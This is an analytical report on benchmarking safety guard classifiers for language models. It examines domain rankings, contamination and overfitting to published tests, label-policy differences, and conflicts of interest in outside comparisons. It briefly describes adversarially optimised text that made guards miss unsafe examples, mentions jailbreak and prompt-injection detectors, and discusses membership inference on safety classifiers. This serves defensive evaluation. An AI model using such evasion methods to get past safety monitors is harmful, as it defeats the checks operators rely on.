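The broadest evidence on guards across different subjects comes from GuardSet-X, a dataset first called Poly-Guard (unrelated to the PolyGuard model). Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 official policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. They extracted over 1,000 rules and had language models with weak safety training write examples that break each one. They then produced a safe counterpart on the same topic for each unsafe example, so about half the items are unsafe.

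Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards and built none of them, so the differences between domains are not a home advantage in the usual sense. The table shows F1 scores for six of the guards in six of the twelve domains reported. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard, MD-Judge 2 comes from OpenSafetyLab, and "GPT-4o as guard" is OpenAI's general model with a moderation prompt.

| Guard | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
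|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o as guard | 76.8 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |

Different guards do best in different areas. One of the two Granite Guardian models comes first in seven of the twelve areas, mostly those with formal language, such as finance, law and human resources. GPT-4o leads in all three social media areas, where Granite Guardian 3B is fifth each time. GPT-4o is 6 points ahead of Granite Guardian 3B on messaging and 17 points behind it on both the EU AI Act and education. Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o to help extract the rules from the policy documents, but any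 advantage this may have given it was not enough to put it first outside social media.

A guard's rank on code is weak evidence of whether it would be useful. On a test where half the items are unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7. The best of the 19 guards on code has an F1 of 64.0, so none of them beats that trivial strategy on F1.

Newer versions of a guard are not always better. Llama Guard 4 beats Llama Guard 2 in the three social media areas but loses to it in the other nine. Kang and colleagues looked more closely at rules from Instagram, which Meta owns. Average F1 on those rules rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. But on hate speech, a common harm that guards have handled for years, F1 fell from 0.78 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.73 for Llama Guard 4. Meta's policies may have helped its guard on Instagram,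 but Llama Guard 4 also improved on Llama Guard 2 across groups of platforms that include many Meta does not own. The gain therefore looks more like a change in subject coverage than an advantage on Meta's own rules.

GuardSet-X can become less neutral as developers train guards on its examples. *GSPR* (2025) trained its guard on the dataset's human resources and education examples, along with data from Aegis and WildGuard. That guard's scores in those two domains would not be comparable with those of the 19 guards in the original test.

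Adding attacks changes the ranking again. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading guards had all caught and appended text optimised to make a guard miss them. Granite Guardian 5B, which had the highest F1 in both human resources areas and on code, missed 93% of these examples on average. WildGuard, which had not led in any area, missed 20%. A company screening ordinary staff requests could reasonably choose Granite Guardian 5B, while one that expects determined attackers would do better with WildGuard.

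## How much of the advantage is overfitting to published tests?

Most safety benchmarks are public, so a guard's developers may train on them or on similar data. A guard overfitted to published tests scores well on their items and worse on new prompts of the same kind. Overfitting can add to home advantage, but it can also raise a guard's scores on other teams' tests. Some guards score far lower on newly written prompts. Overfitting is only one possible reason, and the published results rarely separate it from the others.

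### Four explanations for a lower score

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Test items or near copies turn up in the training data, and the guard does better on them than on fresh items written in the same way |
| Fitting the style of published tests | No items overlap, but the guard does worse when someone rewrites a published item in another style without changing its meaning |
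| Harder items | People and models that have seen neither test also make more mistakes on the new one |
| A different policy | People applying the guard's own policy disagree with the new labels, or the guard recovers when it receives the new policy |

Contamination and fitting a style are both forms of overfitting. Harder items and a different policy would lower a guard's score even if it had not overfitted. Several of these causes can occur together, and they can be related. For example, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data. A guard may therefore do better on leaked items partly because they are easier.

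Matching a test's style in training can raise a score even if no test items leak into the training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier from the company Billennium. One of their test sets, Gadzi Język, consists of requests phrased as commands, while most of their training data was statements. They generated new training prompts about crime, phrased as commands, and the score on the test's crime category rose by 31 points to 98.5%. None of the 520 test items appeared in the training data. In a more controlled comparison, removing only those prompts from the best version's training data lowered average F1 by 4.6 points. Some of the gain may be a real improvement, since people phrase requests to chatbots as commands.

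*When Benchmarks Lie* measures a similar effect by testing classifiers on held-out datasets. It reports AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out items from datasets it had trained on and 0.912 on datasets it had not. Across four models, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Leaked test items do not explain the gap, because the test items were kept out of the training data in both cases, but the unfamiliar datasets may also have had different labelling rules.

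### Ten guards on newly written prompts

Some large falls come from a neutral comparison. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most set a request in a professional context. Each guard saw each prompt once, and a program turned each guard's answer into a verdict.

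Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, which Young describes as the best generalisation of the group. Young suggests that training data contamination may have caused the falls, and recommends that buyers judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

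These accuracy figures are hard to compare because the two sets have different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 62% of the published prompts are harmful (800 of 1,300), compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). Accuracy combines two rates:

accuracy = (share harmful × share of harmful prompts caught) + (share harmless × share of harmless prompts passed)

Llama Guard 3 8B passes 97% of harmless prompts but catches few harmful ones. If it caught 22% of harmful prompts in both sets, its accuracy would be 51% on the published set and 27% on the new one. Accuracy would therefore fall 24 points with no change in the guard's ability to detect harm, close to the 26-point fall Young reports.

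Young's tables also give each guard's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts and all 510 harmless ones. The last two columns below use these figures to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimates assume that each guard let through the ten harmless new prompts at the same rate as harmless prompts overall.

| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
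|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
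| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

With only ten harmless prompts in the new set, a different assumption about them could move the last column by at most about 7 points. (The tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard, is missing from Young's comparison of published and new prompts.)

Correcting for the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts removes nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's reported fall in accuracy, leaving about 3 points. It shrinks ShieldGemma-9B's fall from 28 points to about 9. Qwen3Guard passes harmless prompts about as often as it catches published harmful ones, so the change in mix hardly affects its accuracy. Its detection rate falls by about 61 points, far more than the small size of the new set could explain. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B also have large falls that the mix does not explain.

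A guard's detection rate can fall very little on new prompts and still be low. Llama Guard 3 8B barely falls because it misses about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B catches 48% of new harmful prompts, only slightly more than the 44% that IBM's 3.3 8B model catches, and it wrongly flags 34% of harmless prompts, compared with 12% for the 3.3 model. Their reported gaps differ mainly because the 3.2 model does much worse on published prompts.

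Unreadable answers probably lower that model's score too. Young counts it as right on 49.9% of all harmful prompts, but reports that it let only 12.5% of them through. The remaining 38% or so presumably had no readable verdict. In 11.1% of the model's responses, Young detected it answering the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Its steady score across the two sets therefore partly reflects how consistently it failed to give a verdict, and is weak evidence of how well it recognises unfamiliar harm.

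### Why did Qwen3Guard miss so many new prompts?

Some of the misses may be disagreements about policy, because the new labels follow Young's own idea of what a guard should refuse. Some prompts concern refunds outside a shop's returns policy, which a guard built around violence, weapons and self-harm has little reason to flag. Ten more are borderline cases that include ordinary questions about household safety and study, and Young appears from the totals to have counted all ten as harmful. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). This shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards' makers may have had a different one.

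Disagreement over labels would have to be very widespread to explain the whole fall. Qwen3Guard caught about 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts and missed about 95. Bringing its detection rate back to 91% would require relabelling about 91 of those misses as harmless, which is two-thirds of all the prompts that Young calls harmful. Removing the ten borderline prompts would raise the rate only to about 32%, even if Qwen3Guard had missed all ten.

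The new prompts also seem to be harder. Every guard in the table caught a smaller share of them, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed. But difficulty alone would probably lower all the scores without changing the order much, whereas Qwen3Guard went from about 8 points ahead of Granite Guardian 3.3 8B on published prompts to about 14 points behind it on new ones.

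One would expect that reversal if Qwen3Guard had fitted the published tests more closely. But the new prompts may also have suited IBM's Granite Guardian better, for reasons unrelated to contamination. Kang and colleagues found that IBM's guards did best in areas with formal language, such as finance and law, and 75 of Young's 135 new harmful prompts use a business or research setting.

Set-up is a less likely explanation for Qwen3Guard's results. Young tried seven prompt templates on five of the guards, and Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. This is only weak evidence about the new prompts, because they make up a tenth of the total, so a ten-point change in accuracy on them would move the overall figure by just one point.

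Young says that contamination "cannot be definitively proven" and lists differences in style, distribution and ability as alternative explanations. The study did not search any guard's training data. Qwen3Guard's 61-point fall is good evidence that its published score was a poor guide to its performance on this new set, but nobody can yet say how much of the fall is due to overfitting.

To help separate memorisation from familiarity with style, researchers could write new requests in the style of the published prompts and rewrite published requests in the style of the new prompts. If Qwen3Guard caught the new requests written in the published style, memorised test items could not explain its success, and familiarity with the style would be a more likely cause. If it missed them but still caught published requests of similar difficulty, contamination would become more likely. Annotators would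 also need to label every item under each guard's own policy. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for another team to run this experiment on the original prompts.

### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger fall and treat it as evidence of memorisation. They compared their detector, also called GuardNet, with several others that look for jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted to take over an AI system). One of these, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on their in-house test but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a test of 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench.

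The perfect score comes from only 50 prompts generated by a language model. The team declares a partial leak because that model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. The test itself was private, so protectai-v2 could have memorised its items only if the language model had closely copied public prompts. But familiarity with common attack patterns would be enough to explain a high score.

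ProtectAI's detector may have scored zero on JBB-Behaviors because the test doesn't match its task. The detector is designed to flag prompt injection, while JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, and a harmful request need not contain an injection. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that the same detector also caught 0% of harmful requests in the paper's own collection, which suggests that its zero on JBB-Behaviors has little to do with which test items were in its training data. It caught only 8% of indirect injections in that collection, so it also performs poorly on some attacks closer to its intended use.

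The figure of 0.000 is also odd in itself. Neves and colleagues say they ranked the detectors by their highest F1 across thresholds. On a balanced test, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so a full search could not have produced a maximum of zero. The detector's AUC was 0.600, slightly better than chance, so its scores contained some information about harm.

GuardNet's score fell from 0.923 on its team's test to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors. Each score uses the threshold that worked best on that test, so both are optimistic. The JBB-Behaviors score is only slightly better than the score from flagging every prompt, and at that threshold GuardNet flagged 85% of harmful prompts and 53% of harmless ones. The drop has the same possible causes as the drops in Young's study.

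Neves and colleagues call JBB-Behaviors "blind" and say that none of the detectors they tested had seen its prompts. But the benchmark is public, and Young lists JailbreakBench among the published tests that guards may have overfitted to. Whether a test is unseen depends on each model's training data. An early version of GuardNet, for example, was trained on jailbreaks gathered by TrustAIRLab, which also supplied at least half of the published harmful prompts in Young's study. If a guard were trained on the same jailbreaks, its score on Young's published set would partly reflect memorization.

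### How can someone check for contamination?

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test items. Górski and colleagues did this for six Polish benchmarks by converting all text to lower case, standardising the spaces and looking for exact matches. Their training data contained 899 of the 900 items from PL-Guard, a benchmark that would otherwise have suited them well, and 765 of the 900 from its adversarial version, because they had collected both test sets as ordinary training sources.

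The classifier had an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard and scored no lower on the adversarial version. Górski and colleagues discarded this result, which might have looked excellent and unusually robust without the search for matching items. On the four benchmarks they kept, F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 after they removed any matching items.

Some of the difference comes from the benchmarks' different policies rather than contamination. In BAN-PL, a dataset from a Polish social media site, the "neutral" posts are ones that moderators left up, and many are full of profanity. The classifier flagged 85.5% of the neutral posts, but at the same thresholds it flagged only 5.5% of text that was safe under its own policy. A control like this is a simple way to spot a policy difference, because a guard that was too strict in general would also flag a lot of safe text.

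Exact matching misses paraphrases and near copies. Górski and colleagues warn that one benchmark they kept comes from the same collection as some of their training data, so similar items may remain. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that discussions of a test, and synthetic data based on it, can still carry the same information after a developer removes the original items.

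*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training language models on reworded test items raised their accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while their accuracy on a control benchmark from the same field did not change. The paper recommends reporting such a control alongside every main benchmark. For guards, the control could be a set of new prompts labelled under the same policy and matched for difficulty. If only the score on the published test rises after training, the guard has probably learned something specific to that test.

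A tester who finds duplicates can also remove them and score the model again. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) does this for classifiers of brain scans. It scores each model on the official test, on the same test without duplicates, and on an outside dataset. If removing the duplicates lowers the score, they were inflating it. The paper warns that an unchanged score doesn't prove the benchmark is sound. The remaining items may still resemble the training data, so the outside dataset is also needed.

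### Can outsiders check without the training data?

Developers can search their own training data for test items, but outsiders often cannot. Górski and colleagues, for example, could not audit the rival guards in their comparison. An alternative is membership inference, which uses a model's confidence to estimate whether it was trained on a particular item. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines the method as a threat to the privacy of people whose conversations end up in training data. The same calculation could help an auditor look for leaked test items.

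The simplest version looks at the probability that a guard gives to an item's correct label. High confidence is weak evidence, because the item may just be easy. A better version compares the guard with a reference classifier that never trained on the item:

membership score = log(guard's probability for the correct label) − log(reference's probability for it)

Suppose the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the reference gives it 0.55. The score is about 0.55, which suggests that the guard may have seen the item. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the score is only 0.01, which is almost no evidence about whether the guard has seen the item.

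Borderline items are therefore the most useful to test. Hughes and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on separate data, so they knew which items each had seen. A third classifier, trained on other data, picked the items it was least sure about. When tested on a classifier that detects users in distress, this method identified 19% of the conversations the classifier had flagged in training, at a false positive rate of 5%. That was 3.5 times as many as the standard methods found, so those methods identified about 5%, no better than guessing.

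A rate of 19% is too low to prove that a guard was trained on any particular item, but it could reveal a leak across a whole benchmark. If the method worked equally well on a guard, it would flag about 19 of every 100 borderline items that had been in training and five of every 100 that had not. The auditor would need the guard's probabilities, which are available for models with published weights, and a reference model that had not been trained on the benchmark. The auditor would also need unseen items written and labelled like the benchmark's. Otherwise the guard might be more confident on the benchmark just because its training data had a similar style, and the auditor would mistake that for memorisation.

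### A contamination column

Mozilla.ai already warns about contamination next to some guard scores. *Introducing any-guardrail* presents its software library, which provides a common interface to many guards. The library's documentation has a page for each guard with a table of benchmark results. Each row lists the dataset, the metric, the threshold rule, the software that ran the test and the source of the score, with a final column for contamination.

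*Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the page that explains these tables, treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test software. In its example of a contaminated score, the detector's developer had trained on the dataset. The contamination warning therefore marks known exposure to a dataset, even if no specific test item has been found in the training data.

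Mozilla.ai's page for WildGuard has a warning beside the guard's F1 of 0.956 on WildGuardMix, the dataset it trained on. Its makers reported a lower F1, 0.889, on the test portion, WildGuardTest. The table lists the dataset version as "unspecified", so it is unclear whether the higher score covers the same items as WildGuardTest, or whether any of the items it covers were in WildGuard's training data.

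A score with an empty cell in this column may still be contaminated. Mozilla.ai's page on *PolyGuard* lists an F1 of 0.966 on WildGuardMix without a warning, although PolyGuard trained on translations of WildGuard's data. WildGuard's score on Aegis has no warning either, although WildGuard's training set included part of the first Aegis dataset. Llama Guard 3, a successor to the guard from Inan and colleagues, scores 0.830 on WildGuardMix, also without a warning. A reader who compared only the scores without warnings would put PolyGuard far ahead of Llama Guard 3 and might attribute the whole lead to better detection.

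The column would be more useful with separate labels for "trained on the test items", "trained on related data", "checked, no overlap found" and "not checked". PolyGuard's score would get the second label. A developer who had searched the training data and found no overlap could use the third and name the search method. Readers need to know the method to interpret that label, because exact matching and a search for paraphrases can give different results.

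## What do outside testers find?

Testers who build no guard model have no product to promote, but most of them reuse published datasets to avoid the work of making new ones, and guard makers wrote some of those datasets. An outsider's careful, honest comparison can therefore still favour a guard whose makers supplied part of the test.

### Did IBM train on the test it won?

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) is the broadest outside test. It comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has no guard model of its own in the comparison. The benchmark combines 40 datasets, five of them new. Bassani and Sanchez considered more than 100 existing datasets and rejected any that an automated tool had labelled. Four of the new datasets are machine translations of about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. The fifth, UnsafeQA, contains 22,180 answers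 that an uncensored language model gave to unsafe prompts, and half of the answers are safe.

IBM's Granite Guardian models came out after the paper. In 2025 they took six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard, which averages F1 over six pooled sets. The table shows six of its 15 guards. The last row, calculated from the share of unsafe items, is the score of a guard that flags everything. (For responses, it assumes that the set consists of BeaverTails and UnsafeQA, whose combined size matches.)

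| Guard | All six sets | English prompts | English responses | Four translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 85.5 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive | 82.2 | 85.0 | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.3 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| MD-Judge | 74.3 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 68.5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.9 | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.6 |
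| Flagging everything | about 75 | about 76 | about 68 | about 76 |

IBM had six of the 15 entries, which made it easier to fill the top ten. But its four best models would also take the first four places if only the English text counted. Translation affects MD-Judge more, which ranks 11th overall but would be fifth on the two English sets alone. The translations make up two-thirds of the average, and MD-Judge does worse on them than a guard that flags every prompt.

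*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM trained the 3.0 models. It does not name any GuardBench test set among the training data, but the training has looser connections to three GuardBench datasets. IBM's annotators labelled about 8,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each with a model's response, and BeaverTails also drew prompts from HH-RLHF. IBM had a language model generate harmless prompts that look dangerous, using examples from the ten categories of XSTest. IBM also adapted its list of harmful topics from Do-Not-Answer.

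These connections could make parts of GuardBench more similar to the data IBM's guards were trained on, but they are much weaker than training on the test items. There could be a closer match, because Padhi and colleagues say the training data includes open-source datasets but don't give a full list. The paper also doesn't cover four of IBM's six entries, which are later versions.

In IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Padhi is pleased that the guards did well on "benchmarks we hadn't tested them on". IBM hadn't tested them on the whole GuardBench collection, but its own paper had already reported results on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation dataset, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and BeaverTails, which are all part of GuardBench.

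IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 8B leads Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B by more on GuardBench, an outside benchmark, than in IBM's own tests. Padhi and colleagues at IBM report a lead of 4.8 F1 points, while the lead on GuardBench is 7.9 points on English prompts and 6.8 on responses. Granite Guardian's lead over ShieldGemma-9B is smaller on GuardBench, at 13 points on prompts and 23 on responses, compared with 35 in IBM's paper. IBM had given ShieldGemma only one policy, on dangerous content, which made it less likely to flag other kinds of harm.

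### Why does the leader change from test to test?

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-4B came first in another outside comparison. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 items. The three researchers work for Domyn, an AI company with no guard in the ranking. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B came fifth, Llama Guard 4 12th and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 13th.

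This order depends on ranking the guards by recall. Harsh and colleagues argue that missing harmful content is worse than raising a false alarm, but a guard that flagged every item would have a recall of 100% and beat all 14. Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of the safe items. It ranks second by F1 and fifth by accuracy, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard ranks first on both. The testers also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have come tenth by recall.

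The labels are a bigger problem. About 85% of the items, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of snippets of web text. Harsh and colleagues labeled a snippet unsafe if Google's Perspective API gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. Bassani and Sanchez had left this dataset out of GuardBench because a tool produced its labels.

The table gives percentages, with recall and accuracy measured at the standard cut-off of 0.5. Harsh and colleagues also tried other cut-offs. Most items are labelled unsafe at a low cut-off and safe at a high one.

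| Guard | Recall | Accuracy | F1 at 0.3 | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 84.0 | 70.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 | 49.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 52.5 |
| WildGuard | 73.8 | 70.7 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 68.8 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3 | 58.6 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 51.3 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 54.7 | 95.1 | 70.7 | 39.2 |

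Qwen3Guard ranks first of the 14 guards by F1 at a cut-off of 0.3 but tenth at 0.7, where Granite Guardian leads. The rankings are roughly stable for recall but not for F1, although Harsh and colleagues describe them as stable. At 0.5, only six guards have a higher F1 than a guard that flags everything would, and at 0.3 none do.

Perspective's labels also reflect a policy, because they measure how toxic a text sounds. EthicalEye, a small classifier, caught 92% of the profanity in the test but only 19% of the violence. It has the third-highest F1 on RealToxicityPrompts, yet it caught 7% of the harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama Guard 4 had the opposite pattern, catching 81% of the violence but 12% of the profanity, which is not a category in Meta's taxonomy. Its 12th place therefore mostly reflects a difference in policy. Google made Perspective, but its own guard, ShieldGemma-2B, came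 11th, so coming from the same company as the labelling tool did not help it much here.

Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark from the Illinois Institute of Technology, takes about 200 items from each of seven datasets and balances safe and unsafe items within each. One of the datasets is ToxiChat, an older set of dialogues unrelated to ToxicChat. Hu used computing resources supported by the US National Science Foundation and credits from OpenAI. The credits paid for tests of two general OpenAI models, which Hu left out of the ranking.

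Hu tested four dedicated guards on six of the seven datasets. Hu reports false alarms and misses separately, so readers can calculate how the ranking would change with the mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

The table's last two columns weight each guard's false alarms by the share of safe items and its misses by the share of unsafe ones.

| Guard | False alarms | Misses | Errors if 50% of items are unsafe | Errors if 5% are unsafe |
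|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 27.0% | 6.1% |

WildGuard makes the fewest errors on a balanced test, which agrees with AI2's own ranking of it above Meta's guards. If only 5% of prompts are unsafe, ShieldGemma makes the fewest errors, even though it misses half of all harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 makes about half as many errors as WildGuard. An operator may reasonably care more about misses than about false alarms, though. If one miss counts as much as ten false alarms, WildGuard is best again, even at 5%.

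In GuardBench, 61% of the prompts are unsafe, which helps explain why strict guards do well on it. Nineteen of its 40 datasets contain only unsafe items, and Bassani and Sanchez warn against relying on good results from those datasets alone.

### How does an outside test inherit home advantage?

An outside test inherits home advantage when it includes a benchmark that one of the competing teams wrote. If a tester gives equal weight to several benchmarks, the effect on the average is easy to estimate:

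inherited advantage = home advantage on that benchmark ÷ number of benchmarks

Artificial Analysis's June 2026 comparison used 7,232 prompts from three datasets: 1,699 from AI2's WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. AI2's own guard, WildGuard, was one of the models compared. The Qwen team's scores suggest WildGuard's home advantage on WildGuardTest is about 11 points, though that estimate is uncertain. Because the three datasets were weighted equally, an advantage of that size would add 3.7 points to WildGuard's average.

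WildGuard may also benefit from familiar data on ToxicChat. Its ToxicChat score fell by 10.3 points when AI2 left real user prompts out of the training data, a difference that would add another 3.4 points to its average. Familiar data could therefore raise WildGuard's average by about 7 points, even in a comparison by a company with no stake in WildGuard.

Artificial Analysis ran the comparison "in partnership with NVIDIA", which had several guards in the test. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently but does not explain in the article what NVIDIA contributed. NVIDIA dates one of these guards, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, to June 2, 2026, the same month as the comparison. None of the three datasets is NVIDIA's own, so its guards had no home benchmark. But the prompt for another NVIDIA guard, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, opens with the same instruction as WildGuard's.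 NVIDIA researchers have trained guards on WildGuard's data before, so WildGuardTest may resemble this guard's training data too.

Artificial Analysis shows its scores only in interactive charts, but it prints every classifier prompt in full, so readers can check the set-up. It wrote its own guideline for ShieldGemma, which it describes as broader than Google's four categories. The guideline mentions weapons, fraud, hate and several other harms, but not sexual content, which is one of Google's four. ShieldGemma may therefore have let through some sexual prompts.

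Two of the datasets in Safety-Flag come from AI2 and NVIDIA, which each have a guard in the table. Hu acknowledges that their guards, WildGuard and Aegis, trained on data overlapping with the benchmarks of the same name. These two guards also have the lowest miss rates, but the overlap cannot explain all of WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3. On the five benchmarks other than WildGuard's own, WildGuard's average miss rate would be only 13.1% even if it had missed nothing on its own benchmark, while Llama Guard 3's would be at least 21.4% even if it had missed every harmful item there.

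The Aegis items may favour NVIDIA's guard for a different reason. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six datasets. On the Aegis items, the models agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.91) but less well with the original labels (0.68 and 0.61). On the other five datasets, they agreed with the labels with a kappa of at least 0.84. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some Aegis labels follow rules that an outsider would not guess. NVIDIA's guard had labelled examples to learn those rules from. Hu has published each guard's verdict on every item, so anyone can recalculate the ranking without the Aegis or WildGuard items.

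A guard model can have a similar advantage on a benchmark its makers didn't build if they trained it on that benchmark's public training data. MD-Judge is a version of the general model Mistral 7B fine-tuned on safety data, including the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Bassani and Sanchez also tested the original Mistral with MD-Judge's written policy, so the two models had the same base and the same rules. The table gives their F1 scores.

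| Test | MD-Judge | Mistral with the same policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 81.6 | 67.1 | 14.5 |
| BeaverTails | 88.7 | 74.0 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 77.4 | 77.9 | −0.5 |
| XSTest | 85.8 | 87.8 | −2.0 |
| UnsafeQA | 84.2 | 76.9 | 7.3 |
| All English prompts, pooled | 86.1 | 85.6 | 0.5 |

MD-Judge's extra training added more than 14 points on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, the two tests whose training sets it had used, but almost nothing on the pooled English prompts. MD-Judge also led by more than 10 points on two of the other 15 English datasets scored by F1, so the training also helped more generally. But a buyer who saw only the ToxicChat and BeaverTails scores would greatly overestimate its overall lead.

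Bassani and Sanchez mark those two scores with an asterisk to show that MD-Judge had trained on the matching data. The marks are useful but incomplete, because two older classifiers that Bassani and Sanchez describe as fine-tuned on ToxiGen have no asterisk beside their ToxiGen scores.

Overlap is harder to spot when a guard's training data and a test share an earlier source. IBM trained Granite Guardian on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. NVIDIA's Aegis test and BeaverTails also include prompts from HH-RLHF, and SafeRLHF includes prompts from BeaverTails. The next table compares Granite Guardian 3.0 8B with the best Meta or Google guard on each test in IBM's paper that had both safe and unsafe items, excluding tests of refusals. It uses AUC, which does not depend on the threshold or the proportion of unsafe items.

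| Test | Any prompts from HH-RLHF? | Granite Guardian | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Yes | 0.924 | 0.860 | 0.064 |
| BeaverTails | Yes | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.064 |
| SafeRLHF | Yes | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.024 |
| ToxicChat | No | 0.940 | 0.955 | −0.015 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | No | 0.918 | 0.922 | −0.004 |
| XSTest responses | No | 0.979 | 0.994 | −0.015 |

Granite Guardian leads on all three tests that share a source with its training data and trails slightly on the other three. IBM wrote none of these tests, and Padhi and colleagues say they favoured datasets unlike the training data. Six tests are too few to prove that the shared source explains the results, and Meta also used Anthropic's prompts to train the first Llama Guard. Still, one would expect this pattern if familiarity with the prompts helped.

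The same source probably explains little of IBM's lead on GuardBench's English prompts, because most of those prompts come from other datasets. It could matter more for the response set, because about a third of it appears to come from BeaverTails.

### What about tests from companies that sell guards?

Some companies that test other people's guard models also sell their own. White Circle, for example, released its *CircleGuardBench* leaderboard alongside two of its own guard models, and reports that they beat ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation tools and Meta's PromptGuard on all key metrics.

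White Circle wrote the test's taxonomy, whose 17 categories include cheating at school and creative writing about crime. Not every rival guard covers those subjects, so the test has the same potential for home advantage as one by Meta or Alibaba. White Circle also reused some existing material, drawing on HarmBench and user queries from LMSYS and listing BeaverTails among its sources.

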